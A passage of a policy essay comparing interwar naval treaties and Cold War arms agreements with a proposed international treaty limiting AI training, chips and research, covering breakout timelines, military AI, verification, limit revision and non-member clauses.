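The Washington Treaty let navies convert unfinished battlecruisers into carriers. The danger in AI is the opposite conversion, from a permitted use to a forbidden one, as when Japan fitted larger guns to its Mogami-class cruisers after the treaties lapsed. A government that left an AI treaty could try to train a forbidden model in data centres that had been running permitted ones.

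A country that broke the ban could train an AI model in much less time than a navy needed to build a battleship. If it kept 100,000 H100 chips, which would have cost about $3 billion in 2025, and ran them at 40 per cent of full speed, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. Scher and colleagues accept that other countries might have little time to respond. They estimate that a country breaking the ban might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled existing chips and chip factories, but they favour keeping the chips so that people can go on using today's AI.

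Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, as *The Closing Window* warns. Stockpiling would be hard to prove, because a large purchase could be ordinary growth. Hendrycks and colleagues say that investment in AI training doubled every year for nearly a decade. Power stations would be even easier to justify, because they have many other uses.

### Military and cyber AI

Laird asked for a cruise missile and other weapons soon after the 1972 agreements, which did not restrict cruise missiles. A limit on training would similarly leave armed forces free to use any AI model that complied. Lamberth and Scharre report that armed forces worldwide are already working on AI for their weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider such weapons increasingly essential to military strength. Most growth in military AI under a ban would therefore continue a trend that began before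 it.

A treaty might still speed it up, because defence ministries could ask for new AI programmes in return for their support, as the Japanese navy and the American Joint Chiefs did with other weapons. This is a guess from two precedents, since no government has yet tried to ratify a limit on AI.

Competition in military AI could be dangerous without producing superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They also mention advanced drones that could give one country a sweeping advantage without threatening its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

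Developing drones would probably bring states less close to superintelligence than developing cyber weapons would. A drone can use a small model that only navigates and recognizes targets. An AI system that attacks computer networks has to be good at programming, which also helps with AI research. Secrecy creates another risk. *The Closing Window* warns that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in sensitive military data centres, and could use those chips for forbidden training as well as for weapons.

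### Permitted work can produce the forbidden system

The main difference between the historical cases and AI is that permitted AI research could bring superintelligence much closer, and perhaps produce it without anyone intending to break the treaty. Cruiser orders kept some shipyards and gunmakers in business, which helped navies return to battleships later, but a navy still had to spend years building each battleship.

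The earlier calculation of spending and danger assumed that the limited weapon and its substitute stay separate. With AI, a small shift of effort into better algorithms could be very harmful, while a large shift into drones might matter much less. If superintelligence would speed up all military research, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a failure of the ban would also affect every other kind of weapon.

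| Where effort goes | Historical case | Does it lead back to superintelligence? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Heavy cruisers | Yes, unless progress needs ever larger runs | Scher and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues |
| Many copies of a model | MIRVs | Yes, if they can do AI research | Forethought |
| Projects just under the limit | Ryujo | Only as efficiency improves | Inference |
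| Chips and power | Convertible hulls | Yes, if a country leaves or cheats | Scher and colleagues |
| Cyber AI | Cruise missiles | Possibly, through programming skill | Inference |
| Drones | Cruise missiles | Probably not | Inference |

AI progress is also harder to undo. Governments closed the gap for heavy cruisers in 1930 and for the SS-20 in 1987 by limiting or destroying weapons that they could find and count. Barnett judges progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse. He says the same of dangerous models, because their owners can copy them easily and could not prove to a rival that they had deleted every copy. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

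### Remedies with a historical record

The AI treaty draft restricts training, chips and research together, much as the London treaty of 1930 limited several classes of ship. The AI limits support each other, because slower progress in algorithms keeps the training limit meaningful for longer and monitoring chips makes that limit harder to exceed in secret.

A broad treaty also requires more verification and gives opponents, such as Katō Kanji's faction in Japan, more to object to. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check the research ban through interviews, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Interviews would stop working once AI systems could do the research. Governments would then also have to monitor how people run models, including on small clusters, which would be much more intrusive.

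Scheduled revision is necessary, but the eight years that the Washington powers allowed would be far too long. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would improve more than 6,500-fold over eight years. The draft AI treaty calls for a review conference every three years and also includes a faster procedure for changing the limits.

Even frequent revision of the limits would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. If they improved 3-fold each year, governments would have to cut the training limit from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations after three years to hold the permitted capability steady. If they improved 6-fold each year, the limit would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft requires any approval. Even at the slower rate, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster would fall from 16 chips to less than one. Scher and colleagues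 warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could monitor them. Revision could therefore correct a limit that was somewhat too loose, but could not replace restrictions on research.

Definitions by function avoid some of these problems. The AI treaty draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As with the ban on blinding lasers, developers could not get round this definition with a technical change. But inspectors would have nothing to measure before someone builds the system, and a test afterwards could come too late.

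A more useful definition might cover AI that can do a large share of AI research. *The Closing Window* counts such systems among catastrophically dangerous models, and researchers could test for the ability at an earlier stage. The test would still be imprecise, because programming and mathematics have many other uses. Governments could use the training limit as a warning and the functional test as the rule. This combination is an inference from the laser ban and the naval tonnage limits, and nobody has tried it.

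Finally, a treaty needs a clause covering countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, but no one enforced the limits elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

The draft treaty denies chips to countries that stay outside it, and permits sanctions and, as a last resort, force against forbidden projects. An escalator clause like that of 1930 would instead let members match an outsider, which would restart the race the treaty is meant to stop. The draft's approach partly resembles that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which, according to the draft's notes, limited the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel still built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving.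 The nuclear treaty could survive those four failures, but a single failure would defeat an AI treaty if the draft is right about superintelligence.
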